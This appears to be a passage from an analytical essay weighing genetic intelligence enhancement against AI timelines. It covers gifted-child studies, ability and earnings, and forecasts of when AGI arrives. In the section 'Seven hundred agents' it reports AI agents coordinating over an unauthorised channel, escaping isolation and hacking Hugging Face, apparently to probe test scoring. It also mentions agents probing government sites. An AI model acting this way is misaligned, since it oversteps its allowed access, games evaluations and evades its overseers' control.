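In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calculates that selection could add 3.3 SD of IQ, the 50 points mentioned earlier. If the genetic correlation between the test and the ability he wants is 0.6, that ability would rise by 3.3 × 0.6, or about 2 SD. The average child would then score at a level that about 1 person in 2,000 reaches today, but her level in the ability he wants would be one that 1 in 44 reaches.

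The difference is much larger for the children with the highest ability, whom Benson-Tilsen cares about most. About 1 child in 20,000 would score above 7 SD on the test, but only about 1 in 6 million would be above 7 SD in the ability itself. To raise the average child's ability to 7 SD, the laboratory would have to raise test scores by nearly 12 SD.

The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, since nobody has a good test of philosophical ability. Even scores on existing mental tests share only part of their genetic variance. De la Fuente and colleagues (2021) found that a common factor explained about 58% of the genetic variance across seven tests in UK Biobank, while the rest was specific to particular tests. The short reasoning test that the embryo companies rely on has a two-minute limit, so it partly rewards speed. A child selected on it would probably be quick, but a hard research problem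 can take ten years.

The correlation may be very low for some of the qualities on Benson-Tilsen's list. If the genetic correlation between IQ and creativity were 0.20, the same as the correlation between the scores, a gain of 7 SD in IQ would bring a gain of 1.4 SD in creativity. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports one's own opinion, and found that intelligent people show it almost as much as anyone else. If so, someone at 7 SD in IQ could be about as biased as other people and much better at defending her mistakes.

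A laboratory could reduce the problem by selecting on several measures at once, including real achievements. That would require DNA from very large numbers of people who had been assessed on those measures, which researchers don't have.

### How large a change would do harm

The best evidence about how healthy an optimised human would be comes from people who are naturally very able. Calvin and colleagues (2011) combined 16 studies of more than a million people and found that those who scored 1 SD higher on intelligence tests when young were 24% less likely to die during follow-up. Some of this difference is due to better jobs and education. Williams and colleagues (2022) compared about 16,000 people in UK Biobank who scored more than 2 SD above the mean with people of average ability. The high scorers had fewer anxiety disorders and no more of most other mental illnesses, but more allergies.

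Almost no evidence supports the fear that a child who gained 5 or 10 IQ points would be sicker. Parents who choose one embryo from five are also choosing a child they could have had without selection.

Exceptionally intelligent people provide evidence about smaller genetic gains than their scores suggest. Someone 6 SD above the mean did not get there through genes alone. If genes account for half of the variance, they would on average contribute about 3 of the 6 SD, and upbringing and luck would contribute the rest. A child whose genes alone added 7 SD would be more than twice as far from the average genome as von Neumann probably was. By this reckoning, people have already lived with genetic gains of up to about 3 SD, or 45 points, and nobody has lived with more. Very few people have come near even that, so evidence becomes scarce well below 45 points.

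Somewhere beyond that, ill health becomes a serious possibility, mainly because settings may overshoot. Narrowness also becomes a serious possibility if the overlap with autism continues in a straight line, though projections range from 12% to 40% and many autistic people are highly capable. Nothing in the data on living people suggests that a gain of 1 or 2 SD would make anyone narrow.

The evidence in humans is weakest for infertility. Kong and colleagues (2017) found that Icelanders with more of the variants linked to education had fewer children, but they also had them later, which suggests the cause was more how they lived than difficulty conceiving. Gardner and colleagues (2022) found that men with more damaging mutations in important genes were more likely to be childless, apparently because they were less likely to find a partner. Removing such mutations might raise both intelligence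 and the number of children people have. The results in guppies and chickens are a reason to check fertility at 7 SD, but infertility would not stop the enhanced person from doing research.

Poor judgement could be a problem even if nothing went wrong with the enhancement. If the genes for judgement and for test scores overlap only slightly, judgement would lag behind test scores after a gain of any size, and the gap would widen with every round of selection. This may be a bigger weakness than a bad heart in someone whom others expect to solve problems whose solutions they cannot check.

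A careful programme would therefore raise ability by 1 or 2 standard deviations at a time, select for health as well, and see how each group of children turned out before going further. Each step would take at least twenty years.

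## What higher ability has bought people and machines so far

Suppose a laboratory did all this and produced a healthy adult several standard deviations above average in intelligence. Nobody can yet observe what she would do with her ability, but psychologists have followed thousands of unusually able children into middle age. AI systems also now do work that used to take teams of experts, and researchers can ask which of their advantages made this possible.

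### Twelve-year-olds who took the SAT

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, explain that Stanley's team first looked for children who scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. Such a test can't rank these children, because most of them get nearly everything right. So the team gave them the SAT, an American university admissions test for people four or five years older. Their scores varied as widely as the older students' did, though few of the children had studied algebra.

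SMPY has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups. The three oldest groups differ in how high the children had to score, and Lubinski and Benbow give the share in each who had earned a doctorate by about age 33, counting law and medical degrees:

| Group | People | Share with a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 2,188 | about 25% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 778 | more than 30% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 501 | more than 50% |
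| US population | | about 1% |

The figure for the top 1 in 10,000 covers only those who qualified on the maths test. The 1-in-10,000 threshold is 3.7 SD above the mean, or an IQ of about 156, so SMPY's ablest group starts roughly halfway from the mean to Benson-Tilsen's target.

Stanley's team recruited these groups over about ten years, and doctorates might simply have become more common. Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow therefore compared people within the same group. Among children in the top 1%, the highest quarter had averaged 620 on the SAT maths test at age 12, and the lowest quarter 455. More than twenty years later, the highest quarter had more doctorates, more patents, higher incomes and more tenured posts at the 50 best American universities.

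RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from a company that sells IQ tests, cites ratios from a later review by Lubinski. The highest quarter were 3.56 times as likely as the lowest to earn a doctorate, 3.01 times as likely to hold a patent and 2.31 times as likely to have an income in the top 5%. These are probably ratios of odds, which exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. If 20% of the lowest quarter had earned a doctorate, 3.56 times the odds would mean that 47% of the highest quarter had, a bit more than twice the share.

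It is hard to attribute the whole difference between the two quarters' careers to the effect of SAT scores on university admissions. Universities admit students partly on these scores, so a high scorer gets better teachers and laboratories whether or not her ability helps her once she is there. But by the time these children applied, both quarters were scoring close to the SAT's maximum, so admissions officers could hardly tell them apart.

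The results for the ablest children have held up in a second sample. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) report that 44% of SMPY's top 1 in 10,000 had earned doctorates, 15% held patents and 7.5% had tenure at research-intensive universities. The 44% is lower than the figure in the table, probably because it includes children who qualified on the verbal test. *When lightning strikes twice*, by the same researchers, covers 259 equally able children whom Duke University had identified separately. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 4.3% had tenure at such universities. About 1% of American adults hold a patent, so both groups were far above average, but the figures depend on the sample.

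Ability was far from the only thing that mattered. In an analysis reported in *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016), SAT scores accounted for about 11% of the variation in SMPY participants' patents and scientific papers, and a test of spatial ability accounted for another 7.6%, leaving more than 80% unexplained. Children who skipped a school year were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than equally able children who did not. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest*, followed the fifth group, 714 graduate students at leading science and engineering departments, for 25 years. Those who became leaders in their fields tended to care more about work and work longer hours.

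A laboratory that selected on a single test could also miss the ability it wanted. The psychologist Lewis Terman, who began following gifted Californian children in 1921, turned down two boys who later won Nobel Prizes in physics, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez. Shockley's IQ of 129 was too low for the study. Terman's test was mostly verbal, and Lubinski and Benbow think a maths test would certainly have identified both boys.

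### Whether more ability ever does harm

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) found little evidence for some writers' claim that ability stops helping, or even starts to hurt, above an IQ of about 120. They used data on 48,558 people from four long-running studies in the United States and Britain. They compared each person's score in youth with later results in education, work, health and social life, and checked whether a curve fitted better than a straight line. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or were almost unrelated to it, and nearly all the curves they did find were too slight to matter. Ability explained between 0.2% and about 26% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome.

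In *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, Wai and Brown (2021) found little consistent evidence of a threshold for creativity either. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and the reported levels varied. The psychologist J. P. Guilford, who popularised the idea, could not find the threshold in his own data.

This settles the question for people with IQs of 120 or 130, but it is much weaker evidence about people above 145, because a representative sample of 48,558 would include only about 65 of them. About five would be in the top 1 in 10,000, so a problem that began at 4 SD above the mean would not show up.

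### What top earners and chief executives score

Sweden used to give nearly all young men an ability test before military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) links the scores of 59,000 of these men to their later income. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament, ability did not rise with the prestige of the job.

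Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau in cognitive ability among top earners to luck and family background. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the theory behind this, a mathematical model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. More than a hundred times as many people score above 1 SD as above 3 SD. If an early lucky break carries even 1 in 100 of those above 1 SD to the top, they will outnumber everyone above 3 SD.

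In Finland and Norway, unlike in Sweden, ability rose fastest among the highest earners, with no plateau. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints the abstract of the study, by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, which covered more than 350,000 men in each country. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), an early draft on the Finnish data, Terviö found that 29% of the top 1% of earners had reached the highest of the army's nine bands of test results. He called the contrast with Sweden a mystery. Conscription in Sweden and Finland was similar enough that the tests are unlikely to explain it.

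In all three countries, the very highest earners are only about 1 SD more able than the average man, which matters more for enhancement. An ordinary correlation would produce this even without a plateau. Suppose ability and earnings correlate at 0.3. The top 1% of earners are on average 2.7 SD above the mean in earnings, so they would be about 0.8 SD above it in ability. By the same reasoning, someone 7 SD above the mean in ability would on average be 2.1 SD above it in earnings. She would earn more than about 98% of people, but she would not control the economy.

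Terviö also looked at how much the most able people earn, which is a different question from how able the top earners are. He found that earnings rose with ability all the way up. Men in the top 1% for ability were among the country's top 1% of wage earners in about 11% of the years he observed. High ability therefore greatly improved their chances of being top earners, but in most years they were not.

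Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used Swedish military tests of more than a million men to study who becomes a chief executive. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. These executives were about as intelligent as doctors, but army psychologists had rated them half a standard deviation higher on qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability. They were also taller. On all three traits combined, the typical chief executive was in the top 5%, but more than a hundred times as many other managers had a better combination and never got the job.

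Wai draws a different conclusion about power. He told Clynes that people who scored in the top 1% as children "really do control our society." Some of his evidence is weaker than the Swedish data, because studies of famous people often have to infer their ability from the university they went to, and rich families have an advantage in getting their children into the best ones. But he and the Swedish researchers could both be right. Suppose 1 in 100 of the ablest 1% end up running a large organization, compared with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. The ablest would then be ten times as likely to get such a job, but they would hold only about 9% of them.

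SMPY's figures fit this. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science by a statistician who joined the study at 11, quotes the results for two of the groups after four decades. In these groups, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies. Both figures are far above what you would expect from a random group of Americans, but most participants held neither position.

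Invention seems to depend on ability more directly. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the middle score. One likely reason is that a proof or a machine works whatever people think of its creator, whereas a chief executive needs a board to appoint her and employees to follow her. The enhanced woman in the opening example would therefore have a better chance of finding the cure than of running the company. These studies also measure how well people do compared with others. A million enhanced people could not all be chief executives, but they could all make discoveries, which would benefit other people too.

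### Whether able people make able groups

Groups do most of the important work, and a group may not be as clever as its members. Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on mental tests. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called collective intelligence, explained more than 40% of the differences between groups.

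"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (2010) found that a group's general ability across tasks correlated only weakly with its members' own intelligence, at 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest score. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, when no one dominated the conversation, and when they included more women.

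Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three similar studies with 312 people and got nearly the opposite result. Individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while the number of women and how members shared the conversation made no difference. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. With 192 groups, the first team would almost never have found a correlation of 0.15 if the true one were around 0.9. The two teams must have measured different things, perhaps because Bates and Gupta's tasks were closer to an IQ test or because they corrected for noise in the scores.

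In 2021, Woolley and others pooled data from 1,356 groups. They found the common factor again, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skill did. This is the largest body of evidence, though it comes partly from the people who proposed the idea. If they are right, a team of people at 7 SD would waste much of its ability unless its members listened to one another, whereas if Bates and Gupta are right, the team would be about as exceptional as its members. None of the groups had to work together for longer than an experimental session, so we can't infer much from either result about a laboratory that pursues one problem for ten years.

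### What AI systems did in 2026

The AI successes of 2026 differ in how much they owed to better thinking and how much to speed, copies or persistence.

The clearest example of speed comes from software. Bun is a program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, says AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of it from one programming language to another in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. He works for Anthropic, the AI company that owns Bun, so his account isn't independent. A programmer who translated and checked 500 lines every working day would need more than four years to do the same work.

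Translation of this kind suits machines unusually well because the old program already specifies what the new one has to do, tests show when something has gone wrong, and different agents can work on different files. No step seems to require an idea that a good programmer would not have. The agents needed to be competent, since a thousand copies of a model that kept misunderstanding the code would only have produced more faulty code. Once they were competent enough, most of their advantage came from their speed, their numbers and their ability to work through the night.

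Genewein and colleagues list another case in which persistence probably explains most of the success. An AI system found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Thousands of skilled programmers have worked on that code for more than thirty years. Many of them could presumably have recognised each flaw if they had looked in the right place for long enough, but nobody has the patience to examine every line with the same care.

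Mathematics gives a better reason to think that machines are gaining in quality. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerns whether a fluid under an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time, the kind of question that very able mathematicians have failed to answer for decades. If the proof is correct, it would be hard to explain as the sum of many hours of ordinary expert work. OpenAI then released several hundred more mathematics papers in one batch, more than any human mathematician could write in a career. Many of these come with proofs that a computer has checked line by line, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Readers can't tell from the finished papers how many failed attempts came before each one.

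### More attempts or better ones

With enough attempts, a mediocre thinker can look brilliant. If a program has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it will solve the problem about 95% of the time when given 300 attempts. To separate the effect of more attempts from that of ability, researchers have to test the same model on the same problems with a fixed number of attempts and then with a larger number.

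*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on 300 real faults in published software. An inexpensive model fixed 15.9% of them on the first try. With 250 tries at each, it fixed 56%, more than the 43% the best system of the time managed in a single attempt. On these problems, extra attempts more than made up for the model's weaker thinking.

The 44% of faults that the model never fixed in 250 tries are just as important. If it had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every try, it would have fixed practically all of them. The unfixed faults were like the cure that depends on an idea no good biologist would have in a lifetime, and a better model has since fixed many such faults that the old one could not fix by repetition. Today's models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date, but repetition will likely still solve some problems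 and not others at a higher level of difficulty.

The 250 attempts also helped only because tests showed which one had worked. On problems without such a check, the researchers' methods for picking the right answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even when a correct answer was among them. Alignment would be such a problem if Yudkowsky is right that nobody can safely test a solution.

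Where machines' attempts can be checked, repeated attempts will become steadily cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of model performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or even thirteenfold. At tenfold a year, the money that pays for one attempt today would pay for a thousand in three years.

### Talking people round

Persuasion is less like a search, because the listener usually gives each speaker one chance. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. Extra copies of the AI could not have helped within a single conversation, so the AI must have been better at the conversation itself.

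That doesn't necessarily mean it had deeper insight into people. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded mainly by filling their answers with factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less. The methods that made the systems more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A debater might do equally well if she could recall and type twenty relevant facts in a few seconds. That would take speed and memory as much as understanding, and a higher IQ would help her find good arguments but not type faster.

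Copying matters once someone runs a campaign. A charity with a thousand copies of the system could hold a thousand conversations at once. If each copy were three times as effective as a human fundraiser, the charity would have the equivalent of 3,000 human fundraisers, with a factor of three coming from better persuasion and a factor of a thousand from copying.

### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out hacking tasks when many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to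 find out how the test's scoring worked.

This is the closest example so far of Bostrom's "copy clan". No agent needed to be much more able than the others, because each could build on what the rest had found. A human who wanted 700 skilled accomplices would have to recruit them one by one, and eventually someone would refuse and call the police. The agents were not perfectly united either, since about 500 did not take part.

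The attack shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves, but it is harder to tell how much organising helped. The agents were also very good at hacking, and a single agent might have succeeded if given as many hours as all of them combined. Separating the benefit of cooperation from the benefit of more work would require comparing the group with such an agent.

### More code, few more products

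Most of these cases are successes that someone chose to report. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) instead studied what happened when software developers adopted AI more widely. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

If developers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30% increase in releases would mean that coding had been only about 36% of the work. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fitting it into a product. This calculation treats the largest increase in coding speed as typical, so coding's true share could well be higher. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little. Either way, the developers ran into the kind of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and their output of finished software rose far less than their coding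 speed.

Judging by the download figures, another limit is that people have only so much time to try new programs. Even an enhanced programmer who wrote better software than anyone else would compete for the same users. The Bun translation avoided these problems because Sumner already knew what he wanted and Bun already had users.

### Beyond the tested range

No one in these studies comes close to 7 SD, and extrapolating to that level gives very different results depending on the starting figure. About 1% of Americans hold a patent, compared with 15% of SMPY's ablest group, who average about 4 SD above the mean. If the odds kept rising at the same rate, about 60% of people at 7 SD would hold one. Starting from the Duke group's 9% gives about 35%. The existing data also can't rule out that the benefit levels off just above 4 SD, in which case the figure would stay at 9 to 15%. Patent counts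 give a minor gadget the same weight as the transistor, which Shockley helped invent, so they could miss most of what an extraordinary mind contributed.

The evidence from machines has a different gap. AI systems already far exceed any human in speed and memory capacity, but their abilities are uneven, and no one has observed a system that far exceeds people in every respect. Nor has anyone built one that thinks much better than people while limited to human speed, a single copy, and an ordinary person's memory. Without such a system, researchers can compare more attempts with fewer, or a new model with an old one, but they cannot measure what much better thinking would achieve by itself.

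## Whether enhanced people could arrive in time

Biologists can't yet make an enhanced embryo, and even if they could make one today, the child wouldn't be old enough to do research until the late 2040s. In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge estimated how long enhancement would take if the world pushed ahead as fast as it could. He expected 15 to 30 years to develop the technology for wide use, about 20 more for the first children to grow up, and a few more for them to solve something important. His total was 40 to 50 years, or some time between 2065 and 2075.

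### How soon machines might get there

Most forecasts for AI give much earlier dates. Some of the earliest come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

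In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a simple version of the reasoning behind such dates. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If AI now makes programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date moves to spring 2030. A large error in the estimate of the current speedup therefore shifts the forecast by only about two years, but the forecast depends on the doublings continuing.

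Forecast dates moved again in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues relied on that figure to predict that AI would probably be better at AI research than the best human team by the end of 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly all mental tasks by then.

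Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the second prediction. METR measured progress in AI research, which is weak evidence about fields where data are harder to collect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years.

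The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel of experts it surveyed in spring 2026. Using a demanding definition of AGI, the panel gave a median date of 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the panel is right, enhanced people could well arrive first, although 2050 is still 15 to 25 years before Millidge's dates. Enhanced people would arrive decades too late if Kokotajlo's group is right, unless someone stopped the machines.

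### Benson-Tilsen's reply

Benson-Tilsen accepts that if AGI comes within 15 years, genetic enhancement will be "almost totally useless" against its dangers. But in his 2026 *FAQ* on the subject, he argues that nobody should be more than 80% sure that AGI will come that soon. By AGI he means a machine that can think originally, improve itself and probably take over the world soon afterwards, so an automated coder would not count.

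He thinks current AIs are good at tasks for which people have left many examples. On this view, they have improved rapidly largely by absorbing human work, and that improvement is little evidence of whether they can produce new ideas. They still need far more examples than people do. He also expects AI to speed up AI research less than the forecasters think, because the most important research is not writing code.

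A commenter replied that Benson-Tilsen's case had weakened since he first made it in 2023, citing later advances that included reasoning models, autonomous agents and new theorems. Another pointed out that a model trained by trial and error can learn to solve problems its trainers could not. In the strongest and more recent example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. That is hard to reconcile with an AI that can only imitate, although mathematics suits trial and error unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Benson-Tilsen's doubt about short forecasts is therefore still reasonable, but his explanation for the progress so far now looks weaker.

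He has a second argument for people who expect AGI soon. They mostly want a pause in AI development, which he calls the top priority in *New cause area*. But he doubts that a pause could hold forever, so he thinks the world has to use the time to find a lasting solution. Even if enhanced people could not solve alignment, they might find a way to keep a ban in force, or make enough progress on disease and poverty that fewer people would want to gamble on AGI. He suggests that even a credible plan for enhancement might reduce the motive to build AGI, though he expects a small effect.

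### What ten years would be worth

His third argument is a calculation. Suppose that enhanced people would end the danger in 50 years, and that extra effort now could bring this forward to 40. The effort would save the world only if AGI would otherwise have come between years 40 and 50. If the chance of AGI is *p* in every year that it has not yet arrived, the chance of that is

(1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>

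Benson-Tilsen gives the answers for 5% and 10% a year, and both are correct. The other two rows use the same formula.

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance that 40 years pass without it | Chance that it first comes between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 13% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If the chance of AGI is 20% a year, the effort is practically worthless. But a constant yearly chance poorly describes what most people with short forecasts believe. They usually think that AGI will probably come soon, and that if it doesn't, they have misunderstood something and it may take much longer. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it doesn't, a 3% chance each year after that. The chance that it first arrives between years 40 and 50 is then about 2%, twice what a constant 10% gives, even though this person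 thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in the next decade. This makes Benson-Tilsen's case stronger than his own example does.

His other assumptions make it weaker. He assumes that the danger ends completely in the year the enhanced people arrive, and that AGI is certain to be disastrous without them. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen used a fuller model, in which enhanced people can't solve alignment for the first 20 years after the method exists, and then go through ten stages of research that take an average of two years each. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, having the method in 10 years instead of 20 lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points. With a 10% yearly chance, it lowers the risk by only about 0.4 points.

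He says these numbers need reducing further, because enhanced people might fail and AGI might turn out to be harmless. Suppose there is an even chance that the method works, an even chance that the people it produces would solve the problem, and an even chance that AGI would otherwise be disastrous. Then only an eighth of the benefit is left, and the 5.2 points in the table become about 0.6. That figure also assumes a gain of ten years, which is a lot. Bringing the date forward by one year, from year 41 to year 40, would lower the risk by about 0.08 points. Benson-Tilsen could answer that with 8 billion people at stake, 0.08 points is still worth more than 6 million lives.

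### Whether adults would be quicker

Enhancing adults would avoid the 20-year wait for enhanced children to grow up, and the adults could already be trained scientists. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to do this if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without a project of that scale, he expects adult methods to take decades too.

His main reason is the lack of data. Geneticists already have data on millions of people, but someone who tries a new treatment on an adult brain waits a year and learns about one person. Even that result may be unclear, since people improve at intelligence tests with practice. Researchers can't use animals instead, because they can't learn much about human intelligence by testing a mouse's. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility that lets a growing brain adjust to change. Finally, the many parents who want to protect their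 children from disease will pay for most of the technology that genetic enhancement needs. Brain implants and brain editing have a much smaller market.

These are good reasons to doubt that adult methods can produce anyone near 7 SD, but weaker reasons to think such methods would be slower. If researchers needed ten two-year experiments in a row, they would finish in 20 years, and on Millidge's estimate the first enhanced children might not have been born by then. Adult research could take 35 years and still finish at the same time as his fastest case. As a commenter pointed out, adults can also consent, which makes the work easier to defend and to legalise.

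### Better uses of the effort

Critics also say that enhancement is too expensive and too indirect, and that the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Cost is the least serious of these objections. At $100,000 a child, roughly what IVF with a surrogate costs in the United States, a programme of 100,000 children would cost $10 billion. Parents would pay much of that, and AI companies spend far more on computers.

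A bigger problem is that the benefit is indirect. By the earlier estimate, a programme of that size might produce about 150 people above 7 SD. They would choose their own careers, and if one in ten went into AI safety, 15 would work on it. Perhaps 15 would be enough, but a donor who wants to make AI safer has to pay now for a benefit that depends on which careers strangers choose in the 2060s.

Benson-Tilsen answers the third objection by arguing that hardly anyone works on enhancement. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on enhancement. If everyone separately picks the most important field, nobody works on the second most important, even when a few people there could achieve a lot. A moderator who featured the *FAQ* on the forum LessWrong found this broadly right, despite probably expecting AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen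 does.

But the *FAQ* also contains an argument for working on a pause instead. Benson-Tilsen observes that if enhancement is the only lasting solution, getting it a year sooner is worth the same as making a pause last a year longer. If there are other solutions, the extra year of pause is worth more, because it gives all of them more time. A longer pause also helps if enhancement doesn't work.

### What the law allows

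No country expressly permits heritable editing. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that involve heritable changes to embryos. The ban is a clause in the yearly budget, so it would lapse if Congress left the clause out. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison, after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. Germany's maximum sentence for altering reproductive cells is five years. About 30 European countries have ratified a treaty that forbids heritable changes.

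British law bars fertility clinics from using embryos with altered DNA, with an exception for one kind of mitochondrial disease. It also requires eggs and sperm to come from a person's ovaries or testes, which rules out growing them from other cells (IVG). Laws that cover only editing might not stop a laboratory from selecting embryos over several generations, though regulators would still have to approve the procedure.

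Benson-Tilsen expects these obstacles to give way once scientists show that the methods are safe. One commenter thought he had the problem backwards, arguing that law and stigma keep people out of the field and that AI researchers' beliefs about AGI make no difference. Benson-Tilsen replied that IVF also faced stigma at first, and that dozens of people have told him that forecasts that AGI will come soon are a main reason they don't think enhancement will help.

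The British exception shows how long the process can take even when a government supports it. Scientists in Newcastle showed in 2010 that they could move the nuclear DNA of a fertilised human egg into another egg with healthy mitochondria. Parliament legalised the treatment in 2015, and the team reported its first eight babies in 2025. If IVG followed the same path after a first success in 2035, the children would be born around 2050 and reach adulthood around 2070, close to the middle of Millidge's range. Countries could save some of that time by changing their laws during the research, since many already let scientists study edited embryos that will not be implanted.

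### Whether AI would do the biology

AI might shorten the time needed to develop the technology. Suppose that would take 22 years without AI, followed by 20 years of childhood and five of research. If AI made the development five times as fast, the total would fall from 47 years to about 29. Making it a hundred times as fast would still leave about 25, because the children would not grow up any sooner. Even a fivefold speed-up may be optimistic, because careful scientists would want to see healthy monkeys born from laboratory-grown eggs before trying the method on people, and a macaque takes about four years to become an adult.

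An AI that could do decades of biology in a few years would also be close to the AGI that the enhanced people are supposed to make safe. If it were already safe, it could help enhance anyone who wanted to be enhanced, probably including adults, but nobody would need enhanced people to solve alignment. If it were not safe, the children would grow up too late to help. AI therefore helps Benson-Tilsen's plan mainly in the narrow case where governments allow AI tools good enough to speed up biology but stop companies from building anything much more capable. His calculation leaves this out because he assumes that the arrival of AGI and the progress of enhancement are independent.

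### How long a pause would have to be

The pauses of 2026 were short. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), and had released new models by late November. A 40-year pause would be about a thousand times as long as the summer pause.

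People in the industry have started asking for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate on a slower pace. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Neither has proposed a delay of anything like 40 years. Kokotajlo's group has a more detailed proposal, Plan A, which would use global regulation to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. An enhanced child conceived in 2027 would be 12 by then.

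Shorter delays still improve the odds. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, a ten-year pause would raise the chance of getting through the next 40 years without it from 13% to 21%. But a pause also gets harder to enforce as computers improve. If hardware kept getting 1.5 times better for the same money every year, the computing for a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $90 after 40 years. The trend may not last that long, but if it did, a ban aimed at a few large companies would no longer be enough, and governments would have to limit chips or watch almost everyone who owned a computer.

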